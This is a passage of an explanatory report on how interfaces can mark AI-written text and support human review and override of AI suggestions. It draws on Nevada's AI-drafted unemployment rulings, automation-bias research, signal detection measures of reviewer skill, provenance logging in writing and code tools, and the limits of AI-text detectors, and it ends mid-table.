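# Interface design for marking AI-generated content and overriding AI suggestions

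## What a reviewer of AI output has to decide

A reviewer checks text, code, findings or recommended decisions that an AI system produced, and must accept, change or reject them before or after they take effect. The interface has marks that show which passages or values came from the AI, and sometimes what its advice is based on. It also has controls that let the reviewer accept, change, reverse or dispute what the AI offers. An AI suggestion is any text, value or recommended decision from the AI that the reviewer may decline.

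When someone in the US state of Nevada appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and then writes a ruling. In March 2026, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the state was about to give the drafting to a tool run by Google. The tool reviews the hearing record and the documents, checks the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must sign off. Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits* had reported earlier that the tool recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. The draft takes about five minutes, and the human review can add 10 to 30. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not draw on all the documents. The agency's director said both faults were fixed. The contract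 requires the tool's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers.

The referee therefore receives a file containing testimony and exhibits from people and a draft ruling from the AI. The referee has to establish where each part came from and decide whether to follow the recommendation, which knowing the origin does not settle. Seeing that the AI wrote the paragraph on the law helps the referee identify which citation to look up, but the referee still has to check it. The missing documents are a harder problem, because a document that the tool never used leaves no passage for the interface to mark. To notice the gap, the referee needs to see which documents the recommendation is based on next to a full list of what was in the file.

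Reviewers and the people affected by a decision also need different ways to act. A reviewer overrides an AI suggestion by replacing, rejecting or reversing it. To contest a recommendation or decision is to dispute it and have someone reconsider it. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US body for settling disputes outside the courts, separates the two in its service for construction cases. AAA's *AI Arbitrator* describes a process in which the parties validate or edit the AI's analysis, and a human arbitrator then evaluates the case using their comments. According to AAA, the arbitrator revises the AI's draft award if needed and issues the binding one. The arbitrator can therefore override the AI, while the parties can only contest its analysis, and the effect of their objection depends on the arbitrator's willingness to reconsider.

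Overriding an AI suggestion corrects one case but does not change the AI. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient from a designer who watches many cases and eventually retrains the system. They judge each kind of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Similarly, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, not when it is merely symbolic.

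A reviewer's formal authority is easier to document than the effect of the review. *Transforming Public Service* (Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, 2025), the agency's award entry for its tool, stresses that referees keep complete authority over every decision. Its table of results covers turnaround time, federal timeliness benchmarks, consistency and data centralisation, but not how many wrong recommendations the referees caught.

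### Levels of automation, misuse and disuse

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, met this problem decades ago in aircraft, ships and industrial plants. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. The model uses a ten-level scale for decisions. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time, and at level 10 it acts without any input from the person.

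The Nevada tool does much of the analysis and is at about level 5 for the decision, so a ruling waits until the referee signs it. Moving the tool to level 6 would look like a small software change, but a ruling would then go out even if the referee hadn't read it.

The scale describes what a design permits, but is a weaker guide to what people do. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

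The standard terms for the ways reliance goes wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who defined misuse as over-reliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse. Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

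Parasuraman and Riley attributed much disuse of automation to false alarms, which become common when designers ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose one AI draft in 100 is faulty, and a warning catches every faulty draft but also fires on 5% of the sound ones. About five warnings in six will be false, and reviewers will learn to dismiss them.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) defines misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice. With these narrower definitions, researchers can more easily count cases of misuse and disuse.

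Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues replace "vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias covers both commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong directive, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it.

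*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on software that warns prescribers of errors. Correct software support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a control group without the software. They apparently assumed that no alert meant no error, and a referee could make the same mistake about a document that the AI left out.

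Automation bias is one habit that leads to misuse, the outcome in which a reviewer accepts wrong advice. Misuse can also happen when a reviewer checks carefully but the error is too hard to see. A prompt to slow down may help a reviewer with automation bias, but it does little for the careful reviewer, who needs better evidence.

### Four outcomes and two measures

If advice is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it, every case ends in one of four ways.

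| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance (share H) | Disuse (share 1 − H) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Misuse (share F) | Correct rejection (share R = 1 − F) |

The hit rate (H) is the share of right advice that the reviewer accepts, and the correct rejection rate (R) is the share of wrong advice that the reviewer rejects. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer can get a perfect H by accepting everything or a perfect R by rejecting everything.

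Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates so as to separate skill from habit. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a way to study how overseers detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.98) is about 2.05. Shares below one half give negative values. For example, z(0.18) is about −0.92.

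The formulas follow from a simple model in which the reviewer forms an impression of how sound each suggestion looks and accepts it if that impression passes a threshold. Impressions of right and wrong advice follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, but the curve for wrong advice has a lower centre. On a scale measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two centres, the centres lie at +d′/2 and −d′/2 and the threshold at c. The share of right advice above the threshold, H, gives z(H) = d′/2 − c, and the share of wrong advice above it, F, gives z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z(H) − z(F) = d′, and adding them gives z(H) + z(F) = −2c.

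Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves and measures how well the reviewer tells right advice from wrong. At zero, the curves coincide and the reviewer accepts wrong advice as often as right advice. The other quantity, c, measures the reviewer's bias towards or against accepting advice, and its sign is easy to misread. A negative c means a low threshold and a general readiness to accept, while a positive c means reluctance.

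Papers differ in what they call a hit. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's skill at using AI, counts an error that the candidate corrects as a hit and a true statement that the candidate changes as a false alarm. Swapping the roles this way leaves d′ unchanged and flips the sign of c.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, apply the same formulas to a different question. They separate judging the case ("Is this a match?") from judging the advice ("Should I trust this output?"), and they count hits and false alarms for judgments of the case. In their experiment, 290 people decided whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with AI recommendations and some without. In the groups that saw a recommendation, c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the unaided group, so people were declaring a theme present on less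 evidence. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs, so an accuracy score alone would not have shown the change in which errors people made.

Small samples also cause problems. A good AI gives wrong advice less often than right advice, so F is often calculated from a handful of cases. If a reviewer catches every wrong suggestion, F is 0 and z(F) is infinite. Tatasciore and colleagues replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases behind the rate. With five wrong suggestions, all caught, F becomes 0.1. The correction keeps d′ finite, but F is still estimated from only five cases.

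More sensitivity is always better, but the best threshold for accepting advice depends on the situation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. In a case with two options, let q be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the advice is right. Accepting the advice leads to misuse with probability 1 − q, and rejecting it leads to disuse with probability q. If both errors are equally harmful, the reviewer should accept whenever q is above 0.5. If accepting wrong advice is nine times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the threshold rises to 0.9.

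Reviewers can be poor at telling right AI advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on skin lesions, deepfake videos, news headlines and other material. The AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgement, people took its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Treating these pooled shares as H = 0.34 and F = 0.20 gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6, which indicate poor discrimination and a tendency to refuse advice.

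This looks like the opposite of automation bias, partly because of which cases were counted. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where the person and the AI disagreed. Tatasciore and colleagues tested automation transparency, which means showing what an automated system is trying to do, why it advises something and what it expects to follow. They counted every case, including those where participants would have chosen the same option unaided, and c was negative in every condition. There is therefore no general answer to whether reviewers trust AI too much or too little, and a figure for either needs a note on which cases it includes.

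### Why an override rate alone is not enough

Organisations can read an override rate straight from their logs, without knowing which suggestions were right. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI-assisted home search, recommends tracking it and holds that a healthy product shows meaningful overrides. A very low rate does look like rubber-stamping. But the rate mixes good overrides with bad ones. If p is the share of AI suggestions that are right, then

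override rate = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)R

The first term is disuse and the second is correct rejection. Very different pairs of H and R can give the same total.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases with two possible answers each, an AI suggests the right answer in 900. Nevada wrote this 90% rate into its contract. Two teams review the suggestions.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right advice accepted (H) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
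| Share of wrong advice rejected (R) | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Right suggestions overridden, of 900 | 18 | 90 |
| Wrong suggestions overridden, of 100 | 82 | 10 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Errors left after review | 36 | 180 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 3.0 | 0 |
| Bias (c) | about −0.6 | about −1.3 |

If either team had accepted every suggestion, 100 errors would have remained. Team A's overrides reduced that total by a net 64. Team B's increased it by a net 80, because the team overrode at random and nine in ten of its overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the teams apart. At this accuracy, a 10% override rate could leave anywhere from no errors, if every override hits a wrong suggestion, to 200, if every override hits a right one.

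A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. If the AI improves from 90% to 98% right and team A works exactly as before, the team's override rate drops from 10% to 3.6%, which could be mistaken for growing complacency. Team B's rate stays at 10% however accurate the AI is, so an override rate that doesn't change with the AI's accuracy is also a warning sign.

With the improved AI, team A's review also adds errors overall, spoiling about 20 right answers and catching about 16 wrong ones. Review reduces the number of errors only while (1 − p)R exceeds p(1 − H), which with these values of H and R means an AI accuracy below about 97.6%. Above that, team A would have to override more sparingly, unless the errors it catches do much more damage than the ones it introduces. The two-option assumption also makes reviewers look more accurate than they are, because a Nevada referee who rightly rejects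 "deny" must still choose between "approve" and "modify", and can get that wrong.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says organisations should check rejection and correction rates, but warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. It also calls for reasons, review times and a qualitative reading of cases. Similarly, it cautions that few objections may mean that people do not know how to contest a decision or fear the consequences of doing so.

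Visible effort is also an unreliable substitute for evidence that the output is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

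Measuring reviewers' accuracy separately on items the AI got right and items it got wrong can reveal differences between teams and change the verdict on a design. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports this split for 122 items on which the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the AI got right. On items it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

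Such a tally requires cases with a known answer, which are rarely available when reviewers decide live cases. An organisation can create them by having experts re-decide a sample or by slipping drafts with known faults into the queue. Nevada tested the tool on appeals that had already been decided. The same files, including some of the tool's wrong drafts, could be used to test the referees.

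## Recording which words came from the AI

A finished draft ruling does not show which sentences the AI wrote and which the referee added. To display that, the software needs a provenance record, meaning stored data on where each part of a document came from and how it changed. A text editor can build one while people write:

1. The editor logs each event with its time, including typed text, deletions, pastes, prompts to the AI and AI suggestions that the writer accepts.
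2. It gives each new stretch of text, or span, an origin. Typed characters belong to the writer. Text from a built-in assistant belongs to the AI, and the editor can store the model's name and the prompt with it.
3. A paste from another program usually arrives without a source, so the editor has to ask the writer or mark the span as unknown.
4. When the writer changes something inside a span, the editor splits it. A word typed into the middle of an AI sentence leaves an AI span, a human span and another AI span.
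5. Whenever the text grows or shrinks, the editor shifts the positions of all the spans that follow.

### Declared and logged origins

iA Writer, a writing app for Apple devices, has kept such records since version 7. iA, the company that makes it, relies on writers to declare what they borrowed. They paste text as the work of a chosen author, or mark it afterwards. The app recognises the layout of a conversation copied from ChatGPT and offers to mark it automatically. From then on it tracks edits, so words typed over AI text become the writer's own.

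Each author in the record has a name, a kind (human or other) and an optional identifier such as a website. The app stores the spans in a block at the end of the file. *Markdown Annotations*, a forum post about the format, reproduces a sample for a 95-character text that lists the AI's spans as 20,13 37,8 51,11 66,29. Each pair gives a starting position and a length, so the AI wrote 61 of the 95 characters. The block also contains a hash, a short code computed from the text, which stops matching once the text changes.

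Editing the file in another app can make the stored positions wrong. If someone adds five characters near the start, every later span points five characters too early. iA says its app detects the mismatch and warns the writer, who can instead paste the outside edits back through a command that compares the two versions and credits the differences to a named author.

In iA, a writer who copies text between documents can paste it with or without the authorship marks. Sharing the original file keeps the marks, but exporting to PDF, Word, HTML or Markdown removes them, so a reviewer who receives a Word document sees none. The writer can also reassign all of one author's text to another author, so a single command could relabel AI text as human. The marks help writers keep track of what they borrowed, but they are weak evidence for a reader who doubts the writer.

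Humanly, a writing platform for coursework, peer review and personal documents, logs more and relies less on the writer's honesty. *HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 activity labels. Eight cover AI assistance, such as chats, grammar fixes and pasted AI responses. Others cover typing, deletions, the clipboard, and leaving or returning to the writing window. Five are warnings that the software derives from the log, such as when text accumulates unusually fast or has no tracked source. At the end, the platform issues a certificate containing authorship statistics, the log, a replay of the writing and the rules that applied. A digital signature covers selected fields, so readers can check whether anyone changed them later.

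The signature does not protect against text whose origin was logged incorrectly. A writer can read an AI's answer on another device and type it in, and the log will show ordinary typing. Humanly has a detector for automated typing, but Zhu and colleagues tested it on AI agents that operated the editor, not on people copying out AI text. It caught 17 of 20 agent sessions and flagged none of 17 human ones. With so few human sessions, a detector that wrongly flags 16% of people would still flag none of them about one time in 20.

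Zhu and colleagues also surveyed 30 people in each of three roles: setting a task, writing, and checking a certificate. The checkers gave the highest ratings, averaging 4.36 out of 5 for fairness and trust in the evidence. However, they rated fixed screenshots, so the survey did not test whether certificates help anyone catch a broken rule.

### One edited sentence under four rules

Once spans have origins, the software still needs a rule for summarising them. Suppose an AI drafts this 20-word sentence for a ruling:

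"The claimant left her job without good cause because she did not report the unsafe conditions to her employer first."

The referee checks the testimony and replaces eight words:

"The claimant left her job **with** good cause because she **had twice reported** the **faulty wiring** to her **supervisor beforehand**."

Twelve of the 20 words are still the AI's.

| Rule | Result | What could mislead a reviewer |
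|---|---|---|
| Origin: the sentence keeps the label of its first author | AI | The label hides the edit, so a mistake about the wiring would look like the AI's |
| Word-level: count the surviving AI words | 60% AI | The figure suggests that the AI supplied most of the meaning |
| 50% threshold: AI if at least half the words are the AI's | AI | An untouched AI sentence gets the same label |
| 70% threshold: AI if at least 70% of the words are the AI's, otherwise mixed | Mixed | A human sentence with one AI word gets the same label |

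None of the four results shows that the referee reversed the finding. The figure also depends on what the software counts. The 12 surviving words contain 48 of the sentence's 100 letters, so counting letters gives the AI a 48% share, below the 50% threshold. That assumes the referee retyped each replaced word in full. If the referee instead deleted "out" from "without" and added "ed" to "report", the AI's share would be 58% and the label would switch back to AI.

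Deletions distort the record more. If the AI writes "The claimant is not eligible" and the referee deletes "not", every remaining word is the AI's, and all four rules treat the sentence as pure AI text. An event log that keeps deletions would preserve the referee's decision, but a list of surviving spans would not.

A percentage also doesn't show whether anyone checked the text. A referee who swapped eight words for synonyms without opening the file would get the same 60%. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) recommends splitting the description into separate facets for this reason. The core model has Form for the wording, Generation for how the text was produced and Evaluation for how someone reviewed it. An extended version adds Intent, Control and Traceability. Authors can apply the facets to a whole document or to a single paragraph.

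With separate facets, the two referees would have similar entries for wording and different ones for review. Xexéo gives other combinations that a single scale would blur, such as text that is traceable but poorly evaluated, or a passage that the AI helped conceive but wrote none of. The review facet is probably the most useful for deciding what to check most closely. It is also the hardest to fill in automatically, because editing software can log that a paragraph was on screen but not that anyone compared it with the evidence. Xexéo's proposal is a position paper with one worked example, so there is no evidence yet that reviewers catch more errors with it.

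### Attribution of AI-written code

Programmers already keep a detailed history of their text in version control software such as Git, which stores each set of changes as a commit with a message. The command "git blame" shows which commit last changed each line but, as Thoughtworks (2026) points out, not whether a human, an AI or both made the change.

A common way to record AI involvement in a commit is a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message. In DokuWiki's *History log of /plugin/annotations/README.md* (2026), a trailer names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as co-author of a commit that adds a screenshot and a link to a help file. The trailer applies to the whole commit, so a reader cannot tell which part Claude produced.

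The Linux kernel project spent much of 2026 arguing over the purpose of its "Assisted-by" trailer. The project asked contributors to name the AI tool and model version there. In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated a change written by the developer Christian Brauner that shortened the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued that model names gave companies free advertising and reviewers little useful information. Corbet added that at least one maintainer was removing the trailers before applying patches.

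Other developers wanted to know how much the AI had done. Brauner (2026) answered an email on the project's mailing list that proposed comments after the tag, ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet, had taught an agent to list its uses as design, code generation and tests. Brauner preferred to drop the general rule and let each part of the project set its own. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior maintainer, objected to a later proposal to remove the tag, saying it was already useful for many patches he handled.

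The shorter tag went into the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, but the project dropped the tag requirement in October (Posch, 2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*). LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes the news site LWN as saying that maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter. Reviewers read this letter, which introduces a set of patches, before deciding, whereas the commit message stays with the code.

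Reviewers still get the information after the change, but it is harder to find for anyone investigating a defect years later, which is one of LPAR's complaints. Linux kernel documentation still requires the human who submits a patch to review all AI-generated code and take responsibility for it. A separate page, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, asks contributors to state the tools and prompts they used and the portions affected.

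Line-level tools try to record those portions automatically. Git AI, now part of OpenAI, compares a file before and after each edit by a supported coding agent and marks the new lines as AI-written. Lines that the programmer changes between agent runs count as human-written. At each commit, Git AI gathers these marks into a log and attaches it to the commit as a note. To look up a line, it uses "git blame" to find the commit and the line's original position, then checks that commit's log. It also preserves the marks when programmers merge, reorder or copy commits.

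Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a shared format for recording whether code came from a person or an AI. Any tool could read or write it. Each record has an identifier, a time and a list of files with line ranges. The contributor for a range can be human, AI, mixed or unknown. Optional fields hold the commit, the model, a link to the conversation and a hash of the lines, so that software can recognise a block that has moved. The draft specification leaves open where to store the records and what to do when programmers rewrite the commit history, and it does not cover code quality. A valid record can attribute lines 1 to 50 of a file to an AI without naming the model, the prompt or the commit.

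The unit of attribution matters as much in code as in prose. If the referee's edited sentence were on one line of a code file, Git AI's description implies that the whole line would count as human, because a human changed it last. In *Agent Trace*, the line would count as mixed. A commit trailer would attribute the entire commit, including that line, to a human assisted by AI.

### Why style cannot establish a document's history

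A record exists only if someone turned recording on before the writing began. Without one, readers often turn to detectors, which estimate from the finished text whether an AI wrote it. Detectors have become good at classifying documents written entirely by a human or entirely by an AI. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *IDEALENS* that Pangram 4, a commercial detector, flagged 97.3% of fully AI documents and 0.3% of fully human ones across a set of benchmarks.

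Even better software cannot always tell from the wording alone whether a person or an AI wrote a sentence. A referee and an AI could both write "The claimant filed a timely appeal", and the two identical sentences would differ only in how they were produced.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, puts this mathematically. Let P_H(x) be the probability that a human source produces text x, and P_A(x) the probability that an AI source does. Assume that the two sources are equally common and that the detector has perfect knowledge of both probabilities. Its best policy is to name the likelier source for each text, so it errs whenever the text came from the less likely one. Adding up those errors over all possible texts gives

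smallest possible error = ½ Σ min{P_H(x), P_A(x)} = ½(1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources are. At a TV of 0, they produce the same texts with the same probabilities, so the detector can only guess at random. At 0.9, the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time. Perfect detection needs a TV of 1, where no text that a human might write could come from the AI. Longer texts often give a detector more evidence, but the formula does not guarantee that the error shrinks to zero.

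When AI text is rare, most flags can be false, as with warnings about rare faults. In Schnell's example, a detector catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are right, but if 1% are, only 16% are right. With the rates reported for Pangram 4 and 1% AI essays, about 77% of flags would be right, so roughly one flagged writer in four would be innocent.

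The errors may also affect some writers more than others. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI help made the essays look more human to the detectors. Those detectors are old, and another team found no such disadvantage for non-native speakers with detectors built for one standardised exam. The experiment still shows how a detector can flag text for predictable wording, which can have causes other than AI use.

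Text written by both a person and an AI is even harder to classify. Zhu and colleagues point out that a detector cannot distinguish an AI-polished human draft from a human-polished AI draft, though many policies allow only one of them. In a spot check in June 2026, they generated text with the writing assistant in GPTZero's browser extension, and GPTZero's own scan rated it as human. A log of the assistant's actions would have shown that the AI wrote it. Watermarks and signed metadata, which EU rules require for some AI content, also avoid guesswork, but only for systems that add them.

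### Words and ideas can have different sources

In August 2026, Pangram rated a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied that of course he had used AI. His editor, Paul Gigot, defended the piece by saying the argument was Druckenmiller's own but, as Rajendhran and colleagues note, offered no chat logs or other evidence of how the argument came about. A word-level record could not have settled the dispute, since the two sides agreed about the words and disagreed about whose argument it was.

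Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to estimate who supplied a document's ideas. An AI model first reduces the document to an outline, in which each item has a role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of its content. IdeaLens then classifies the outline. The team trained it on a million web documents that Pangram had labelled as human or AI, assuming that the words and ideas in each came from the same source. They also paraphrased the training outlines to remove the original phrasing.

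The tests that matter here used documents whose words and ideas had different sources.

| Material | Source of ideas | IdeaLens correct about ideas | Pangram 4 correct about ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts that an AI polished, paraphrased or reworded | Human | 94.7% | 43.8% |
| Texts that an AI wrote from full human outlines | Human | 93.2% | 7.6% |
| 50 stories that people wrote from AI outlines | AI | 68% | 8% |

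Pangram is built to judge wording, so its low scores on this measure are not a fault. A word-level record would do just as badly, because it would correctly mark every word in all 50 stories as human-written.

IdeaLens is a detector, so it has the same basic weakness as other detectors. It missed 16 of the 50 stories, and only 17 people, all computer science graduate students or faculty, wrote them. It gave the Druckenmiller piece a 98.3% probability of AI ideas, but Rajendhran and colleagues say this score is not direct evidence of how he wrote it.

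One label per document can also fail to show which ideas came from the AI. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, took three to five criticisms from human reviews of scientific papers and had AI models expand them into full reviews. In the reviews by GPT-4o, 27% of sentences contained only the human's point, 69% mixed it with new AI content and 4.5% made a point that was entirely the AI's. Even when GPT-4o was asked only to paraphrase a human review, 5.5% of the sentences introduced a new point. GPT-4o also classified the sentences, so these shares are estimates. Detecting the source of a point was much harder without stylistic clues, with scores on a combined measure of missed and false detections falling from about 90% to about 60%.

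The conversation with the AI gives a reviewer better evidence than any such estimate. If the referee's prompt contains the point about the wiring, the referee raised it before the AI wrote it up. Humanly keeps these chats and *Agent Trace* can link to them, but neither covers a conversation in another app or an idea that someone picked up from an AI earlier.

### Process logs and surveillance

Keeping prompts, deletions and typing patterns makes a record more informative but also more intrusive. A full log shows abandoned sentences, pauses, and every time the writer left the window. Much of this has nothing to do with the AI, yet a teacher or employer may be able to read it all. Zhu and colleagues warn that recording could become routine surveillance and that institutions could use certificates as a shortcut to discipline. Some writers in their survey were uneasy about being recorded. A rating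 that combined the writers' anxiety with their views on accountability and proof of authorship averaged 3.73 out of 5.

Some tools keep authorship data under the writer's control. iA processes authorship marks on the device and removes them on export. Git AI records which lines the AI wrote in the shared code history but stores the conversations with the AI elsewhere, either on the programmer's machine or in a separate store. This approach works well when the writer chooses the tool, but it offers less protection to a student or employee whose institution chooses the tool and runs the store.

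Zhu and colleagues rely more on rules. Humanly shows writers the recording policy before they start, and its designers want local policies on consent, access, retention and appeals. They also argue that a log can protect writers, especially non-native speakers whose polished English attracts suspicion. A log would help someone who is falsely accused, but if certificates become common, a writer who declines to be recorded may look guilty. Writers would then be under pressure to accept recording even where it is officially optional.

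How much recording is justified depends on whether the log is meant to check the writer or the AI. Keystroke rhythms and window changes help an institution catch a writer who breaks the rules. A reviewer looking for the AI's mistakes needs the origin of each passage, the prompt and perhaps the edits made since. The Nevada tool could mark its own text when it inserts the draft, without timing the referee's keystrokes.

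## Showing AI-written text inside a document

Even if the Nevada tool recorded the origin of every sentence, the referee would see uniform black text until the editing software displayed that record. The software can colour the AI's words, set them in a different font, or show them in grey until the writer accepts them. It can also put a timeline or a percentage beside the document, or add marks that open the prompt that produced a passage.

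### Grey text before acceptance

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026, *Who Owns the Text?*) built an editor that shows each AI suggestion in light grey at the cursor and turns it black once the writer accepts it. Suggestions appear only on request and are at most one sentence long, so the writer has little extra to read and can see exactly which words are suggested.

The study tested how AI writing help affects psychological ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own. Each of 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach. For half the participants, the software matched its suggestions to the style of a writing sample. The ownership score was the average of participants' ratings of personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection.

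| | Proposal, compared with email | Cover letter, compared with email | Effect of personalised style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt ownership (1 to 7) | −1.03 | −0.85 | +0.43 |
| Mental workload (1 to 7) | −0.88 | −0.91 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Rated quality (1 to 7) | −0.28 | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Share of the text from AI | +31 points | +28 points | +5 points |

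Personalised style recovered roughly half of the lost ownership. That could matter for review, since a referee who feels less responsible for a paragraph may check it less carefully. But a stronger feeling of ownership is not evidence of better checking, and referees may accept an AI sentence with less checking if it sounds like their own writing. Personalisation led people to accept more AI text without improving its quality, and writers made fewer edits in both AI tasks than in the email. The quality ratings covered style, coherence and argument, not factual accuracy.

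The study also cannot show whether the grey preview helped, because every suggestion appeared in grey, leaving no group without the cue, and the AI tasks differed from the email in genre. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accepted AI text looks identical to the writer's own. They suggest that future text editors keep accepted text marked with a faint highlight or a symbol in the margin, show a running percentage of AI text, and separate the writer's edits from accepted suggestions in the revision history.

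### Colours, timelines and percentages

HaLLMark, an early system for creative writers, keeps AI-written text marked after the writer accepts it. *The Hallmark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2024) describes a screen with the text in one column, a chat with GPT-4 in another and the history of AI use in a third. Words pasted from the AI are orange, and any part the writer rewrites loses its colour. The writer can also mark a passage green to record that the AI influenced it. The software does not detect influence automatically because the detection methods the team tried were unreliable.

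In the referee's edited sentence about the faulty wiring, the 12 AI-written words that remain would be orange. The eight replacements would be plain unless the referee chose to mark them green.

The timeline has a coloured block for each prompt and a grey block for each new line the writer typed. Pointing at a coloured block shows the prompt and highlights any text linked to it. Clicking AI text also opens its prompt. A pie chart shows how much of the text is AI-written, AI-influenced or the writer's own.

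Thirteen published writers spent 20 minutes on each of two short stories, one in HaLLMark and one in a plain editor with GPT-4. AI-written text made up 3.5% of the HaLLMark stories and 13.7% of those written in the plain editor, although the writers sent about as many prompts in both. One writer said that watching the highlights and the pie chart "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine".

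That result shows a change in wording, which the writers could have made by swapping in synonyms without checking anything. They had read a US Copyright Office policy on AI-assisted writing beforehand, which may have made them more eager to keep the figure low.

With HaLLMark, the writers' average comfort with publishing the story under their own name rose from 3.39 to 4.92 out of 7, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Their rating of how well the tool would help them explain their AI use to others rose from 3.14 to 6.31. Some still worried about how readers would use the information. One feared that they would nitpick, and another would share the timeline and highlights but not the percentages, in case readers reduced the work to a single number. Two writers wanted to be able to turn off the highlights, which could become distracting over long use.

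Live percentages caused more trouble in a later study. *Plotania*, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, asked 20 people to write fiction in four 12-minute sessions with different displays. With colour highlights and a live AI percentage, participants rated how clearly they could tell AI text from their own at 5.95 out of 7, up from 5.00, and used the AI slightly less, 2.4 times per session instead of 3.0. The study was too small to detect modest changes in their sense of creative control.

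In interviews, some participants described feeling anxious when the AI's share exceeded theirs. One had written 300 to 400 words of outline and was annoyed to see the AI credited with more. To calculate the percentage, an AI model classified each change, and the designers chose the weights, such as 0.9 for text the AI added when expanding a passage. Hu and colleagues concede that their measure missed the writer's ideas and direction, so the anxiety may have come from a poor measure rather than from seeing the AI's share. They recommend hiding these displays during drafting and showing them at natural pauses, but did not test that timing.

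### Marks that preserve the editing history

A highlight shows which AI-written words remain, but not what the writer asked for, changed or discarded. In *DraftMarks*, Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues (2026) tried to show this history inside the text with marks that imitate those left by working on paper.

| Mark | What it stands for | Variations |
|---|---|---|
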